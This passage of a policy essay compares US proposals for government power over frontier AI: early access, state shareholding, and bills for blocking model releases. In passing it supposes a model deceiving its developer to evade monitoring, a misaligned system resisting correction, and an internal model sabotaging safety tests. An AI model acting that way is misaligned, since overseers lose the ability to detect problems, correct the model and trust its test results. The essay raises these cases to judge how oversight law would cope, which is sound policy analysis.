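The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls this licensing in all but name. It argues that the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since few companies would refuse a request from a government that had just switched off a competitor's main product. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because a 12-day delay does little harm compared with a public quarrel.

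The think tank also worries about who counts as a trusted partner. With no published rules, an administration could secretly give its own party the newest model before an election and deny it to the opposition. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A law with stated criteria would make such favoritism easier to detect.

For transformative AI, the main weakness of early access is that it is timed to a model's release, so it doesn't cover internal use. In reactions collected by Transformer, policy analyst Dave Kasten thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but was more concerned about what companies do with models internally. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

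Early access also has military uses. The National Security Agency is reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, possibly with help from Anthropic employees working inside the agency. A foreign government cannot tell whether the agency uses its month of early access for defence or attack, so it should assume both.

### Shares and the regulator's interest

In the same week as the order, Transformer relayed reports that senior officials had discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had proposed to Trump that OpenAI voluntarily give the government shares. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take 50 per cent of major AI companies' stock as a tax and put the shares into a public investment fund.

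An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on profits and usually a vote. The claim could be worth a great deal if AI replaces much of the workforce and the profits go to a few companies. The vote is worth much less, because the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Alphabet's founders hold the power over their companies' boards. A government with a tenth of the ordinary shares in all three companies therefore could not block a release.

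Two American deals from 2025 show that a government's control over a company need not match its share of the income. In June the government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in return for a golden share, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. In August it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It therefore has more say at U.S. Steel, where it bought no ordinary stake, than at Intel. A golden share in an AI company could let a government veto sending weights abroad or starting a training run above a certain size.

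Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that the public already owns about 26 per cent of the company through the Foundation, a claim that drew a lot of criticism. The Foundation has a charitable purpose, but voters cannot replace its directors or decide how it spends its money.

Owning shares could also make the government a worse regulator. Anthropic was valued at about $900 billion in June. If blocking one of its models cut that by 5 per cent, or $45 billion, a government with 10 per cent of the shares would lose $4.5 billion on paper, and one with half of them would lose $22.5 billion. The officials deciding whether to block the model would know this, and the company's lobbyists would use it to argue against blocking. The government already has some financial interest in the companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, but a large shareholding would make the conflict of interest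 much stronger and more immediate.

A stake in only one developer would be worse, because the state would profit from holding back that developer's competitors. Officials' private investments raise a similar problem. Transformer cites a report that ten members of the administration may hold up to $43.8 million in stock in Musk's SpaceX or xAI. Sanders's tax would at least treat all the major companies alike, and an independent fund could hold the shares without any role in regulation. But a fund that paid for public services from AI profits would still give voters and politicians a reason to dislike a slowdown. Legislators who only want the revenue have other options, such as the taxes on data centres and AI use that some Democrats have proposed.

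OpenAI published a policy blueprint at about the time of Altman's reported pitch. The blueprint called for mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but no government power to "approve or block deployments". If the reports are right, OpenAI was willing to give the government part of the company's value but no say over its releases. A government that accepted those terms would profit if AI went well but would gain no new way to prevent a disaster.

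### Four proposals for stopping a model

Without the power to block a release, a government cannot stop a company that disagrees with it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create this power. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The fourth proposal is a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October.

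| Proposal | Who tests the models | What triggers a block | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators with a federal licence | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards (July version) |
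| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any release without prior approval | The government |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | The commerce secretary |

Anthropic's draft and the July version of FRONTIER use almost the same threshold. Under both, the government could act only against a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under Anthropic's draft the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and any theft, extortion or assault that a model carries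 out without meaningful human oversight.

FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The commerce secretary could therefore stop a company from selling a dangerous model but could not use this power against the Pentagon's lawful use of the same model. The bill does not settle whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit on military AI, the question that divided Anthropic and Hegseth.

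### Who must prove what, and when

In the July version of FRONTIER, the secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a two-step procedure. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too immediate. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

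Every order must state what the company has to do to get it lifted. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and after that to the appeals court there, which sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic in September. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

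FRONTIER would have required the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to include reasons, an expiry date and clear conditions for restoring access, none of which Lutnick gave Anthropic. The bill also makes its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still try to avoid that procedure by claiming a different reason, such as protecting American technology from foreign competitors.

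Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, whatever an independent evaluator had already found. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

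Under FRONTIER, the model stays switched off while the company appeals, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it keep running while the government sues. In an emergency a judge can act within a day, but government lawyers must first gather the evidence, which the company may hold.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, and would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks this arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The position is surprising because Anthropic's chief executive had asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

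Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved, since within four months the government had blacklisted it and then switched off its newest products by letter. A spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than a government that couldn't enforce rules against anyone.

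FRONTIER would give a company most of the protection it needs against a vindictive official, through written reasons, expiry dates and a hearing, without leaving a dangerous model running in the meantime. But a secretary acting in bad faith could still keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, compared with the 18 days the June order lasted. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause on state law, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

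### Warning signs and evaluators

The requirement that a risk be imminent also causes problems. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes FRONTIER for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no actual harm. If a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it within 72 hours. But the commerce secretary could not stop the model without also finding that a catastrophe was present or impending. If a system is misaligned, such early signs may be the only ones anybody gets, because a more capable successor might deceive its developer without being caught.

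FRONTIER's everyday standard for evaluators has a different weakness. Evaluators would judge whether a company has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That works tolerably well for a slightly better programming assistant, but a developer of transformative AI could promise cures for most diseases and argue that these benefits justify a substantial chance of disaster, even though the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

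The evaluators' independence matters as much as the standard they apply. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not be licensed, and companies could pay their own as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER would require evaluators to have a licence and show that they are independent of the industry. It would also protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee, so their main reason to be careful would be fear of losing their licence.

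FRONTIER requires developers to hire such an evaluator only if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would not need one, even if it were about to build transformative AI. Officials could still issue an emergency order against the laboratory, but they would be much less likely to know that one was needed.

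The White House has not waited for Congress to act on safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

### Approval in advance and limits on pace

Under FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft, a company may release a model unless somebody stops it. MONITOR would require approval first, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If officials are slow or overworked, requiring approval delays safe models along with dangerous ones, while FRONTIER allows dangerous models to be released. Requiring approval is the better choice if mistaken releases would be much more harmful than mistaken delays, as they probably would be with transformative AI.

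Schiff had argued in September that all the leading companies should be required to accept independent monitors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

The SAFE AI Act goes further by putting the government's own evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which would close the gap that Kasten saw in the June order. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the other proposals they compare deals directly with the pace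 of development.

The same office would need many more people. A House draft that preceded FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for it, at least ten times its 2024 funding. That would pay for a serious testing programme but is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies the office would supervise. Evaluators working inside a company would depend on its staff for explanations, and some would hope to work for it later.

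In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors describe the bill as a minimum standard that states may build on, with emergency power reserved for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on pace would begin in mid-2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that AI might be fully capable of improving itself during 2027.

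Congress could also give the power to a different department. Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill in July that would require AI companies to have a kill switch. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, a company might receive conflicting instructions during an incident.

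### Owner or referee

All these bills would let the state set rules for AI companies and halt their work, but not own them. Others want state ownership, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who has called for the government to seize the companies. A regulator knows only what the companies show it and can only forbid things, while an owner could move researchers from capabilities to safety and would have no shareholders to satisfy. Ownership would also bring risks of abuse and of a hostile reaction abroad, and the government would have to pay a very large sum in compensation.

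Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes government control. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a strong case for stopping them. On this view, government control protects established companies, slows useful inventions and gives officials power over a technology that people use to speak and learn. The secrecy of the 2026 framework supports his suspicion of officials. But his principle works best when people can correct mistakes afterward, which may not be possible if a misaligned system can resist correction.

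A government loses credibility as a referee if it owns part of one of the companies it regulates, which is another reason to keep shareholding separate from the power to block releases. The referee model also has a weakness that Ackerman's supporters could press. If one company gets far ahead, the state may come to depend on it for defence and public services, and would then find it hard to shut the company's model down.

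Polls suggest that Americans want more control over AI, but they offer little evidence for either side of the debate over government ownership. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Transformer's poll on the 2028 election, which Hashim and colleagues mention, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Someone could want safety rules or a slowdown and still oppose nationalisation, especially if they expected a state-owned project to race harder against China. Pollsters could measure support for nationalisation more directly by asking people to choose between regulated companies and a government project under a named president.

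### Where a worried developer could turn

Suppose a developer discovers that its newest internal model has been sabotaging safety tests. The company can switch the model off without permission, but it needs help with everything else, most of all with competitors that may be a few weeks from the same result and have not noticed the danger.

With early access in place, the company could take its evidence to officials who already know its models and have secure ways to receive it, which would help a great deal in an emergency outside working hours. But under the June order, those officials could only ask the competitors to stop. A government shareholding would add nothing useful and might make some officials reluctant to hear the news.

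Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could order the competitors to stop only after finding that each one's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence of sabotage by one company's model would not prove much about another's unless the companies had trained them similarly. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could order new tests of the largest developers' models, and a provisional order from the secretary would allow 45 days for them. With a government order, the companies would also not have to agree among themselves to slow down, which might violate competition law.

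The time limits are short for fixing a serious alignment problem. A provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days. The company in Karnofsky's example needed at least a year to make its system safe, so the secretary would have to renew the final order three times. Each renewal would require a new finding, which the company could challenge. Limits like those in the SAFE AI Act suit this situation better because they could apply to the whole industry without proof that each model was about to cause a disaster. None of these powers would bind a Chinese developer.

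Partial rights might therefore delay a careful company without helping much. A 30-day review would use up a third of a three-month lead, and less careful developers abroad would not have to wait. But the company would lose less if it used the month for safety work it would have done anyway, and the delay would be well worth it if its American competitors had to wait too.

A government that can halt a model still needs someone to repair it. The company's researchers would do most of that work, because government officials would not have the weights, the computers or enough expertise. A developer needs no new law to begin talks with the government about this. Before an emergency, the two could agree on which official to call, what evidence would justify an order against the developer's competitors, and which outside experts could start work on the model the same day.
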